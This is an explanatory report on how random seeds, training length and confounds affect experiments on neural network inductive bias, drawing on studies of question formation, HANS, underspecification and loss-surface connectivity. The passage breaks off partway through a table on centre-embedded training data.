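# Seed variance, training duration and confounds in experiments on neural network inductive bias

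## What an inductive bias experiment measures

The inductive bias of a learner is everything apart from the training data that influences which solution it reaches. For a neural network, this includes its architecture, training procedure, initial weights and input format. Researchers study inductive bias because two networks can fit the same examples perfectly and still behave differently on new ones. The usual experiment trains two kinds of network on the same data, tests both on a different kind of data, and attributes any difference in behaviour to the difference in architecture. This inference can easily be wrong, because networks with the same architecture can behave differently by chance, longer training can reverse a result, and the two networks often differ in more than the feature under study.

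The definition goes back to 1980, when Tom Mitchell described bias as anything, other than fit to the training examples, that leads a learner to choose one generalization over another. Gordon and Desjardins, who quote him, widened it to any factor that influences the choice of hypothesis. This report follows *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which counts only the factors other than the data.

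Such factors always exist, because data alone cannot determine one rule. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, give a small example in which a function maps 3 to 6 and we must guess what it maps 4 to. The answer is 6 if the function is constant, 7 if it adds three and 8 if it doubles, and for any other answer there is also a function that fits. More examples rule out particular functions, but any finite list leaves many that agree on the list and disagree elsewhere. There is also no best bias for all purposes. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, cite the classical "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method can be optimal across all tasks.

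### Two grammar tasks

An experimenter can measure a network's inductive bias by training it on data that two rules fit equally well, then testing it on inputs where the rules disagree. The best-known case is question formation, in which a network must turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question. The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

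The task comes from Noam Chomsky's argument that children must have an innate constraint, because they all acquire the hierarchical rule despite rarely hearing sentences that distinguish it from the linear one. Others dispute how rare those sentences are. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, tested whether networks with no such constraint built in would learn the hierarchical rule. In a companion task, tense inflection, the network rewrites a past-tense sentence in the present tense and must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The verb agrees with its subject under the hierarchical rule and with the most recent noun under the linear rule. The examples below come from Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), *Sometimes I am a Tree*.

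| Input | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |
| My zebra behind the peacock smiled. | My zebra behind the peacock smiles. | My zebra behind the peacock smiles. |
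| My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. | My zebra behind the peacocks smile. | My zebra behind the peacocks smiles. |

In the first sentence, the relative clause ("that do wait") follows the main auxiliary, so the main auxiliary is also the first one. In the second, the relative clause modifies the subject, so "doesn't" comes before the main auxiliary, "does". The training set contains questions of the first type but none of the second. The designers therefore added a task in which the network copies statements unchanged, and included statements with relative clauses on the subject. This was meant to stop the network from concluding that subjects never take relative clauses.

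The in-distribution test uses new sentences of the training type. Both rules give the right answers on these, so a network that follows either rule scores 100%. The out-of-distribution test uses only questions of the withheld type and counts the hierarchical output as correct, so a network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

That zero depends on careful scoring. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) found in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* that most networks rarely produced the whole question correctly, because they cut it short or confused similar words. They therefore scored only the first word, which is the moved auxiliary. They also dropped test items whose two auxiliaries were identical, since both rules would then start the question with the same word. Most of their networks began the question with one of the sentence's two auxiliaries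 over 98% of the time, which makes a low score good evidence for the linear rule. Without that check, a score of zero might only mean that the network produces nonsense. Because the experimenter decides which rule counts as correct, the score measures agreement with that rule more than skill.

### Architectures and training terms

A neural network computes an output from an input through a long series of arithmetic operations that use many adjustable numbers, called weights. The architecture specifies how these operations are arranged. Training sets the weights in steps. Each step compares the network's outputs on a few examples with the desired outputs and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Networks for text receive their input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

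Recurrent networks read tokens one at a time and update a hidden state after each. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes that state as a summary of the prior context and the only thing the network predicts from. Two common variants, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), use gates to control how much information each update keeps. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position of the input, so each layer combines nearby values and processes a pattern the same way wherever it occurs, which suits images.

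Most current language models are transformers, which rely on attention to calculate how much each available token should contribute at each position. Distant tokens are as accessible as near ones. Transformers do not inherently represent token order, so designers usually supply each token's position separately.

State-space models carry a state forward as recurrent networks do, but the basic kind updates it by a fixed linear formula. *When control meets large language models* (2026) explains that this linearity lets the model run either token by token or, for parallel training, as a convolution over the whole sequence. However, a fixed formula handles context poorly, so Mamba, a widely used design, lets the update depend on the input. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) contrasts state-space models, which compress past tokens into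 their state, with transformers, which retain those tokens for direct access.

These families overlap. Recurrent networks can have attention added, and *MesaNet* (2025) reports that Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, is equivalent to a form of linear attention. Small components also affect performance. Teney and colleagues trained over 6,000 small transformers and found that replacing one standard activation function (the simple nonlinear function between layers) with another improved results on mathematics but worsened them on natural language and code.

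A random seed is the number that determines the random parts of training, mainly the initial weights and the order of examples. A run is one network trained once from one seed. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses and that doesn't change through training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (the size of each weight change). A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some step. Pretraining is a long first stage of training on general data, before a shorter stage on the task of interest. For example, in *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the language model BERT from 25 seeds for two million steps each, and also released 28 intermediate checkpoints from each of five runs.

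Pretraining complicates the study of inductive bias because a pretrained network has already learned from other data. For this reason, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained their transformers from scratch in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*.

### What the score depends on

The out-of-distribution score G(a, r, d, s, t) is the share of disambiguating test items on which a network gives the hierarchical answer after t training steps. The network has architecture a and is trained by recipe r on data d from seed s. The recipe covers every training choice other than architecture and data, including optimizer (the formula for changing the weights), learning rate, regularization and duration. Duration is also listed separately as t because an experimenter can measure G at any checkpoint. Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds for 300,000 steps and tested every 2,000 steps, which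 gives 7,500 values of G for one architecture, one recipe and one data set.

Changing any argument can change the score. McCoy and colleagues varied the architecture in 2020 and found a median G of 0.78 over 100 runs for a GRU with one type of attention, and 0.05 for an LSTM with the same attention. In 2018 they varied the data, using two artificial fragments of English. One fragment used auxiliaries like "can" and "will", which never change form, and the other used "do" and "does", which agree with the subject. All six recurrent architectures chose the main auxiliary more often when trained on the fragment with agreement.

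The training recipe should be specified separately from the architecture, because the training objective can affect which rule a network learns. Ahuja and colleagues tried five objectives, and only ordinary language modelling led consistently to the hierarchical rule across tasks. In ordinary language modelling, the network learns to predict every token of the statement and of the question that follows. Prefix language modelling uses the same kind of transformer but counts only errors on the question. Someone who compared a transformer trained with one of these objectives to a recurrent network trained with the other could easily credit the architecture with an effect of the objective.

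The recipe specifies how to draw a network's initial weights, and the seed determines which weights are drawn. Bencomo and colleagues tested how much initial weights matter by using meta-learning, which searches for initial weights that let a network learn a family of tasks quickly. On a concept-learning task with five examples, accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 across architectures and input formats when networks trained for 200 steps from random weights, and from 0.82 to 0.86 when they started from meta-learned weights. Much of what looks like a property of the architecture may therefore depend on how people usually initialize it, at least on simple tasks like this one.

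### Three kinds of claim

Researchers use G to support claims of very different reach, and often slide from one to another. Let X be the hierarchical rule.

The claim "this run learned rule X" concerns one value of G, with all five arguments fixed. The score is averaged only over test items. With 10,000 items, the number in McCoy and colleagues' tests, its standard error is at most half a percentage point. A score near 100% is therefore enough to establish the claim for sentences of the tested type, but it does not show that another seed would give the same result.

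"Architecture a under this recipe usually learns X" is a claim about a recipe. To test it, an experimenter holds a, r, d and t fixed and varies s. A natural summary is the success rate across seeds, which is the share of runs whose G passes a threshold fixed in advance. Sellam and colleagues instead use the average score over seeds, and they distinguish findings about one particular trained network, which they call an artifact, from findings about the procedure that made it.

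Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained networks on four strings of the form aaaabaaaa, for which the right answer is b. Both "give the middle symbol" (the hierarchical rule) and "give the fifth symbol" (the linear rule) fit these examples, so they used longer and shorter strings to test which rule each network had learned. They trained each architecture 100 times. The transformer followed the hierarchical rule perfectly in 69 runs and the linear rule in none. The LSTM with attention followed the hierarchical rule in 30 runs, and the convolutional network followed the linear rule in all 100. So one-layer transformers trained this way usually learn the hierarchical rule on this task, but a researcher who had trained only one would have had about a three in ten chance of not seeing it.

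"Architecture a prefers X more than b does across reasonable recipes" is a claim about architectures. "Prefers" is shorthand for a frequency. If P(a, r) is the success rate of a under recipe r, the quantity of interest is

average of P(a, r) over recipes − average of P(b, r) over recipes,

with the same data for both architectures and a stated range of training lengths. Fixing a single recipe for both does not make the comparison neutral, because a learning rate that suits one architecture may cripple the other. Somebody has to decide which recipes count as reasonable, and the claim is only as good as that decision. Fixing the seed helps little either. Networks of different architecture cannot start from the same weights, so Sellam and colleagues treat their runs as unpaired samples.

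The more broadly one reads X, the more data such a claim needs. The GRU that scored 0.78 on question formation had a median of 0.00 on tense inflection. A network built around the correct parse tree of each sentence scored 0.99 on question formation and 0.94 on tense inflection. McCoy and colleagues concluded that only the tree-based network plausibly had a general hierarchical bias, and that the GRU's behaviour came from something else about the question task. That seems right, because a preference for one rule in one task is much narrower than a preference for hierarchical rules.

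A network can still learn a rule it does not prefer. When McCoy and colleagues added training examples that showed which rule was correct, a plain GRU and the tree-based network each learned whichever rule the examples supported, with 100% first-word accuracy. Experimenters can therefore measure bias by adding such examples in small numbers, a method called inoculation, and finding how few the network needs to learn the rule.

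Treating a difference between two runs as a difference between two architectures causes errors even on ordinary test sets. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, compared a network design with itself, changing only the seed. On seven language tasks, between 11% and 34% of single-run comparisons gave a "statistically significant" difference, where a sound test of the designs would give about 5%. The significance test was valid for comparing two sets of weights, but readers take its result as a comparison of two designs.

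### Why equal in-distribution accuracy settles none of these claims

Papers often report that two networks reached the same in-distribution accuracy before comparing their generalization. If the training set is ambiguous between two rules, this accuracy can't show which rule a network follows, even with more test sentences, because both rules give the same output on every in-distribution example.

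Qin and colleagues varied only the sentences in the copying task and kept the ambiguous questions unchanged. Every run reached 100% accuracy in distribution. When no copied sentence had a relative clause between its subject and verb, all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule, but when every copied sentence had one, the runs strongly favoured that rule. A run with perfect in-distribution accuracy may therefore have learned either rule, and even if a hundred runs of a recipe all reach perfect accuracy, the recipe's rate of learning the hierarchical rule could be anything from zero to one.

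Comparing architectures is also difficult because two networks with 100% accuracy may be at different stages of training. The rule a network follows can still change long after its accuracy reaches 100% (structural grokking). The networks may also differ in how well they were tuned, since even a badly tuned network can reach 100% on an easy test.

In-distribution accuracy is still needed to check that a network has learned the task. If it hasn't, its out-of-distribution score can't show which of two ways of doing the task it learned. McCoy and colleagues treated one recurrent network's out-of-distribution score as uninformative for this reason, because the network got almost no training-type sentences fully right.

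## How far generalization varies across random seeds

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT (trained the pretrained model further on a specific task) 100 times with the same procedure to measure how much generalization varies between runs. Every run started from the same pretrained weights. The seed determined only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into an answer.

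### HANS and its three heuristics

The task was natural language inference. The network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. The training examples came from MNLI, a standard collection of such pairs from several genres of English.

The out-of-distribution test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) designed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to show whether a network relies on any of three shallow rules, or heuristics. The last two columns of the table give the number of MNLI training pairs that support and contradict each heuristic.

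| Heuristic | Answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is | Mistake it leads to | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | an unbroken string of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

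Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. MNLI is almost as ambiguous as the question-formation data, which are fully ambiguous. Even the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic are weak evidence against it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a network could handle those with a separate rule about negation.

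HANS has ten templates for each heuristic and 1,000 sentence pairs for each template. Each heuristic gives the right answer on only five of its ten templates, so a network that always follows it scores 100% on those five and 0% on the rest. Because the scoring merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment", chance performance is 50%.

### One hundred runs of BERT

On new MNLI examples, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to make the same mistakes. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, every run got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

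On HANS, the runs agreed closely on most templates where the heuristics give the right answer. They differed most on the templates that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic:

| Template | Example of a hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
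| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" → "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" → "The banker called the tourists" | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" → "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
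| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

At least one run got none of the subject-object swap examples right and another got two thirds, although these examples only require a network to tell the subject from the object. The later runs show that the 0% McCoy and colleagues reported for BERT on this template, in the paper that introduced HANS, was the bottom of a wide range. From that paper alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that BERT, once trained on MNLI, ignores which noun is the subject.

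The HANS paper also compared architectures. BERT did much better on the lexical overlap counterexamples than a network that ignores word order and one built on LSTMs, both of which scored near zero. The paper suggested that BERT might make more use of word order. But across the 100 later runs, BERT's accuracy on these counterexamples ranged from 5% to 55%, and a run at 5% would have scored only slightly better than the other two networks. BERT also did slightly worse than a tree-based network on the subsequence counterexamples, but the later runs ranged from 1% to 14% there, so a slight difference means little unless we know how much each network varies.

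Some conclusions hold across seeds. All 100 runs got at most 4% of the passive counterexamples right and at least 99% of the passives whose hypothesis did follow, so they answered "entailment" to nearly every passive pair. They also all scored 3% or less on sentences joined by "or", such as "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author", which does not entail that the athletes saw the author. One can safely claim that BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI in this way, learns to accept these inferences.

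Even that claim covers only one set of pretrained weights, and McCoy and colleagues expected still more variation if the pretraining were also repeated. The claim also leaves open whether the architecture or the scarcity of counterexamples in MNLI is responsible.

### Whether the spread is noise

A finite test set produces some spread even among runs that are equally good. Suppose every run had the same 19% chance of getting each swap example right, independently of the others. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation of the scores would be

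√(0.19 × 0.81 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points.

The observed standard deviation was 17 points, about 14 times what the formula for independent errors gives. Such errors can therefore explain only about half of one percent of the variance. They probably explain less, because the formula gives an upper limit, and their true contribution is smaller when some examples are easier than others.

For MNLI, by contrast, the same formula gives a standard deviation of 0.37 points (9,815 examples at 84% accuracy). The scores of 100 equally good runs would then typically span almost two points. The actual scores spanned 1.2 points, so the spread needn't reflect any real difference between the runs.

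In-distribution differences between seeds have nevertheless worried researchers. In 2021, David Picard tested many seeds and found pairs whose accuracy differed by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Jordan (2023) notes in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* that the two best published methods differed by less than one point for most of that benchmark's history. Le and Cao (2026) report in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that the best and worst of Picard's 50 runs on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, were half a point apart.

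Jordan tested whether such lucky seeds are better. He trained a small convolutional network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and split the test images into two halves of 5,000. The quarter of runs with the best scores on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. The best run on the first half was not above average on the second. The standard deviation across runs was 0.15 points on the whole test set, but Jordan estimated that it would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. In this setting, a lucky seed's high score is mostly due to chance on particular test images, so choosing the best of many runs gains almost nothing.

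That result depends on thorough training. The runs made 64 passes through the training data. When Jordan stopped after four, the real differences between runs had an estimated standard deviation of 0.52 points. Fine-tuning results can also vary widely across seeds on in-distribution data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, and estimated that the real differences had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

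Real differences between runs also grew when the test images came from a different distribution. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The second figure is more than seven times the first but far below the 17 points on HANS. A likely reason is that sketches differ from photographs in many ways, while a HANS template isolates cases where two rules give opposite answers, so runs that learn different rules can disagree on the whole template.

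### Examples that change together

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, separated the two sources of spread. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't. Across runs, the variance of accuracy on N examples is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

The first term comes from each example's answer changing by itself between runs, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second comes from answers that change together, and adding more examples of the same kind does not remove it. Jordan's estimate of the real variance between runs is this second term multiplied by N/(N − 1).

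Zhou and colleagues calculated both terms for ten BERT runs. The table gives the square root of each term, in percentage points, so the two values do not add up to the total.

| Test set | Total | Independent part | Correlated part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical reasoning stress test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

Almost all the spread on HANS comes from correlated answers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this correlation to the design of such test sets, since sentences from one template share most of their words and structure, and they recommend more varied examples. Jordan's analysis implies that the correlation reflects a real difference between runs. These readings are compatible, because runs do differ in how they handle subject-object swaps, but testing a run on 1,000 swaps from one template measures its general handling of grammar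 little better than testing it on a few dozen.

The gap of about four points between the best and worst of ten runs on HANS looks small because each score is an average over all 30 templates. On the swap template alone, McCoy and colleagues found a gap of 66 points. Averaging can make a training recipe look much more consistent than it is, because it mixes the unstable templates with many on which every run scores near 100% or near zero.

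The instability also appeared in models other than BERT and on test sets other than HANS. Zhou and colleagues trained eight networks with ten seeds each and tested them on 12 specialized inference sets. After adjusting for the size of each set, they found standard deviations across seeds up to 27 times as large as on MNLI. This ratio depended heavily on the kind of test. For the eight networks, it was between 1.0 and 2.4 on a set of quantitative reasoning problems taken from real text, but between 2.7 and 22.7 on a synthetic counterpart.

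Low variance across seeds doesn't necessarily mean that a network generalizes well. ESIM, an LSTM-based network without pretraining, varied no more on HANS than on MNLI. It had scored near zero on the counterexamples to all three heuristics in the original HANS paper, so its runs probably agreed because they had all learned the heuristics. An experimenter comparing two architectures therefore can't measure seed variance on one and assume that it applies to the other.

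Zhou and colleagues also checked whether choosing checkpoints differently would reduce the variation between runs. They chose each run's checkpoint by its score on 80% of a specialized set, then tested it on the remaining 20%. For BERT on HANS, the standard deviation across runs fell only slightly, from 1.57 to 1.51 points. On a stress test of word overlap, it rose from 0.88 to 2.70 points.

### Earlier results on artificial tasks

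Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) had already reported large differences between seeds in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, on artificial tasks whose training sets left out certain kinds of input. They trained an LSTM with attention to replace each symbol in a string with three symbols from an output alphabet specific to that input symbol. The training strings had 5 to 10 symbols, drawn from a set of 40, and no symbol appeared twice in a string. A network that learned only the replacement rule would also handle repeated symbols and strings of other lengths.

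All 50 runs scored above 99.7% on strings like those in training. Their scores on other strings varied enormously:

| Test strings | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training strings | 99.85% | 0.03 points | 99.73% | 99.88% |
| With repeated symbols | 86.67% | 13.39 points | 45.70% | 99.85% |
| 1 to 4 symbols | 64.36% | 18.61 points | 32.80% | 96.35% |
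| 11 to 15 symbols | 32.09% | 20.63 points | 0.15% | 97.60% |

The standard deviation on the longest strings was over 20 points. Each test set had 2,000 strings, so independent errors would produce a standard deviation of only about one point. The runs were inconsistent even though Weber and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and dropout (a form of regularization) on strings with repeats and unfamiliar lengths, averaging over several seeds.

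No seed generalized well to both long strings and repeated symbols. The run with the best score on long strings, 97.60%, scored 45.70% on repeated symbols, the lowest of any run. Another run scored 98.55% on repeated symbols and 0.15% on long strings. Across all 50 runs, the two scores had a correlation of −0.71. An experimenter with one run and one of these tests could therefore have reported that the architecture generalizes almost perfectly or not at all, and the choice of test could have reversed the ranking of two runs.

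Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, looked for rare successes in a much larger sample. They gave LSTM-based networks eight lookup tables, each mapping every three-bit string to another, and trained the networks to apply one table after another. For each of the 64 pairs of tables, they withheld two inputs from training. Only a network that had learned to combine the tables, rather than memorizing each pair separately, would get these right.

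They trained 50,000 networks, although McCoy, Min and Linzen give the number as 5,000. About 2% got more than 80% of the withheld inputs right, and 0.75% got more than 90%. As a check, they trained 1,000 networks on data in which the names of the paired tasks had no consistent relation to the tables. None came close to these scores, so the successes were not flukes of the test. At a success rate of 2%, someone who trained ten networks would have about a four in five chance of seeing no successes. They could fairly conclude from those ten runs that this architecture rarely learns to combine the tables, but would be wrong to conclude that it cannot.

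In a question-formation study from the same year, McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained 100 runs of each of six recurrent architectures. With some architectures, the runs consistently favored the same rule, either hierarchical or linear. With others, some runs strongly favored the hierarchical rule and some the linear one. This would be expected if several solutions fit the training data equally well and small chance differences in training determined which one a run reached. McCoy and colleagues explained the BERT results in the same way.

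### Two clusters on a visual task

Runs that differ only in seed can also fall into distinct groups. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to decide whether two objects in an image are identical. They used four kinds of object: random squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real things. They trained on one kind and tested on the other three, with five seeds for each combination.

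The two best combinations started from CLIP, a form of pretraining that matches images with their captions. One was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. After training on squiggles, its median accuracy was at least 96.7% on each of the other three kinds of object. The other was a convolutional network trained on handwritten characters, with medians between 82.1% and 92.8%. But one of the five transformer runs and two of the five convolutional runs did much worse than the rest on all three unfamiliar kinds.

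Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed affected only how the training images were grouped and ordered. Tartaglini and colleagues report medians in their main comparison and describe the failures in a footnote and an appendix. One or two failures don't show in the median of five runs, and a mean would fall between the successful and failed runs, where there may be no runs. The success rate across seeds is more useful, although five runs give only a rough estimate of it.

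### Certified robustness in 2026

Le and Cao extended this line of work to certified robustness. A network is certifiably robust on an image if a program can prove that no change of up to ε in each pixel would alter the network's answer. Proving this is slow, so they trained only ten small convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tried to certify 100 images for each.

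The networks' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but the share of images certified at ε = 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. That share averaged 54.3%, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart. Independent errors on 100 images would produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 points. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.986, so these networks really did differ.

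However, the contrast with accuracy is somewhat exaggerated because Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together. This also allowed training length to differ between runs, which may account for some of the spread in robustness.

A second experiment, on detecting frost in images of Mars, is harder to interpret. At the largest ε, the standard deviation was 11.8 points, clearly above the 4 to 5 points that independent errors could produce on 100 images. At the other five values of ε, it was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, close to that level, and the correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31. Le and Cao conclude that a seed that does well on some images may not do well on new ones. But with only ten networks and 50 images in each half, a correlation that low could easily arise by chance, whether or not the seeds really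 differ.

Le and Cao also list 11 papers that claim improvements in certified robustness of between 2 and 10 points without reporting confidence intervals, and argue that seed variance makes these gains unconvincing. The missing intervals are a serious weakness, but the ten MNIST networks had only ordinary training, while several of the listed papers propose training methods designed to make networks certifiable. Results from those methods could vary much less across seeds, or more. Judging the gains would require measuring seed variance for the methods themselves.

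## Why runs with equal accuracy learn different rules

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. If many settings of the weights reach the same low loss, the data give no basis for choosing between them, and chance details of a run can determine which one it reaches. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks with similar loss on in-distribution data. This is a problem when those networks behave differently on other data.

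D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with data on which the wrong rule scores better. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse. Every run should make the same mistake in such a case, whereas underspecified runs differ from one another. The 100 BERT runs showed both patterns, as they all failed on passives but varied widely on subject-object swaps.

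A simple epidemic model shows how equally good fits to data can lead to different predictions. Suppose each infected person at first infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.25 per day both when β = 0.5 and D = 4 and when β = 0.35 and D = 10. But under the standard equations, 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 36% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data and found that the result depended on the starting value of D. A neural network's random seed similarly affects which of several equally accurate rules the network learns.

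They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images, 0.3 on brightened ones and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones. The runs that did best on ordinary images were not reliably better on corrupted ones.

D'Amour and colleagues also repeated BERT's pretraining, which McCoy and colleagues had held fixed. They pretrained a larger version of BERT from five seeds, then fine-tuned each result on MNLI with 20 seeds. All 100 networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, and these scores were almost uncorrelated with accuracy on HANS (rank correlation 0.07). The published comparison of variance between and within the five groups implies that the pretraining seed accounted for about a sixth of the variance on HANS and over half on a test with spelling errors. Five pretraining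 runs allow only rough estimates, but fixing the pretrained weights clearly hides some of the variation. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result on such a test applies only to the trained network tested, not to its architecture.

### Interpolating between two runs

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss surface, which gives the loss for every setting of the weights, has many local minima that are equally attractive to a learner with a weak inductive bias. A local minimum is a setting from which any small change raises the loss. If the conjecture is right, runs that learn different rules should end in separate regions of low loss, and training should be about equally likely to reach each.

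Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether the regions are separate, using the same 100 BERT runs. They took the weights of two runs, θ_A and θ_B, and built intermediate networks by averaging them:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

They measured the loss of these networks on MNLI without further training. If the loss stays low for every α, the two runs lie in the same basin of the loss surface. If it rises at intermediate values of α, there is a barrier on the straight line between them.

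The first comparison used the five best and the five worst runs on HANS sentences that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. Pairs from the same group were well connected, but pairs from different groups generally had a barrier between them. These barriers appeared on a loss surface computed entirely from MNLI, where the runs had nearly the same accuracy.

Juneja and colleagues based their measure of the separation on barrier height, which is the largest amount by which the loss on the path exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses at its ends. Barrier height can miss a hump between two dips. For example, if the losses at five equally spaced points are 0.50, 0.40, 0.46, 0.40 and 0.50, the barrier height is zero because none of them is above the line at 0.50. Their measure, the convexity gap, is the largest barrier height on any part of the path. In this example it is 0.06, from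 the stretch between the two values of 0.40.

Juneja and colleagues calculated this gap for pairs of runs and used it to sort the runs into two clusters. Cluster membership predicted accuracy on the lexical overlap counterexamples much better than did sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around a run's weights. Some researchers have linked sharpness to poor generalization. Runs in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster used sentence structure but tended to adopt the constituent heuristic, so neither cluster had simply learned the correct rule.

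Fine-tuning BERT to recognize duplicate questions also produced clusters of runs. As training continued, some runs near the boundary between clusters drifted toward the one that generalized better. Runs near the centre of either cluster became more firmly separated from the other cluster, so more training would probably not have made all the runs agree.

Juneja and colleagues found that cluster membership was a matter of degree, with runs near the boundary behaving a little more like those on the other side. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) nevertheless describes dividing the runs by HANS score and dividing them by connectivity as essentially equivalent. The clusters also differed significantly in MNLI accuracy, even though all 100 scores fell within 1.2 points, so the two kinds of solution were not exactly equal in in-distribution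 accuracy.

A loss barrier on the straight line between two trained networks doesn't prove that they occupy separate minima. Juneja and colleagues cite earlier work that found that curved paths of constant loss generally connect trained networks. Their own results support the idea that runs end in distinguishable regions, but leave open whether higher loss surrounds those regions on all sides.

### Centre-embedded sentences and unstable runs

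Qin and colleagues provide evidence on whether the competing solutions are equally attractive. They trained transformers on 50,000 ambiguous questions and 50,000 statements to copy. They varied the share of statements that were centre-embedded, with a relative clause between the subject and the main verb. The rest were right-branching, with modifying clauses after the main clause. The mixtures kept the original sentence structures but used new words. Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds on each mixture, again for 300,000 steps.

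Copying can influence the question rule because these networks learn to predict every word, including those of the statement. In a right-branching sentence, the preceding word is enough to choose the right verb form, but in a centre-embedded one, the network must track the subject across a clause of variable length. Qin and colleagues argue that a tree-like representation makes this more efficient.

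In-distribution accuracy was 100% throughout, but the out-of-distribution results depended heavily on the mixture:

| Centre-embedded share of copied statements | Out-of-distribution result |
|---|---|
| 100% | Runs strongly favour the hierarchical rule |
| 99% | Typical accuracy falls sharply |
| 90% | Stable runs split between the two rules |
| 1% | Runs consistently learn the linear rule |
| 0% | About 25% accuracy, as expected from guessing |

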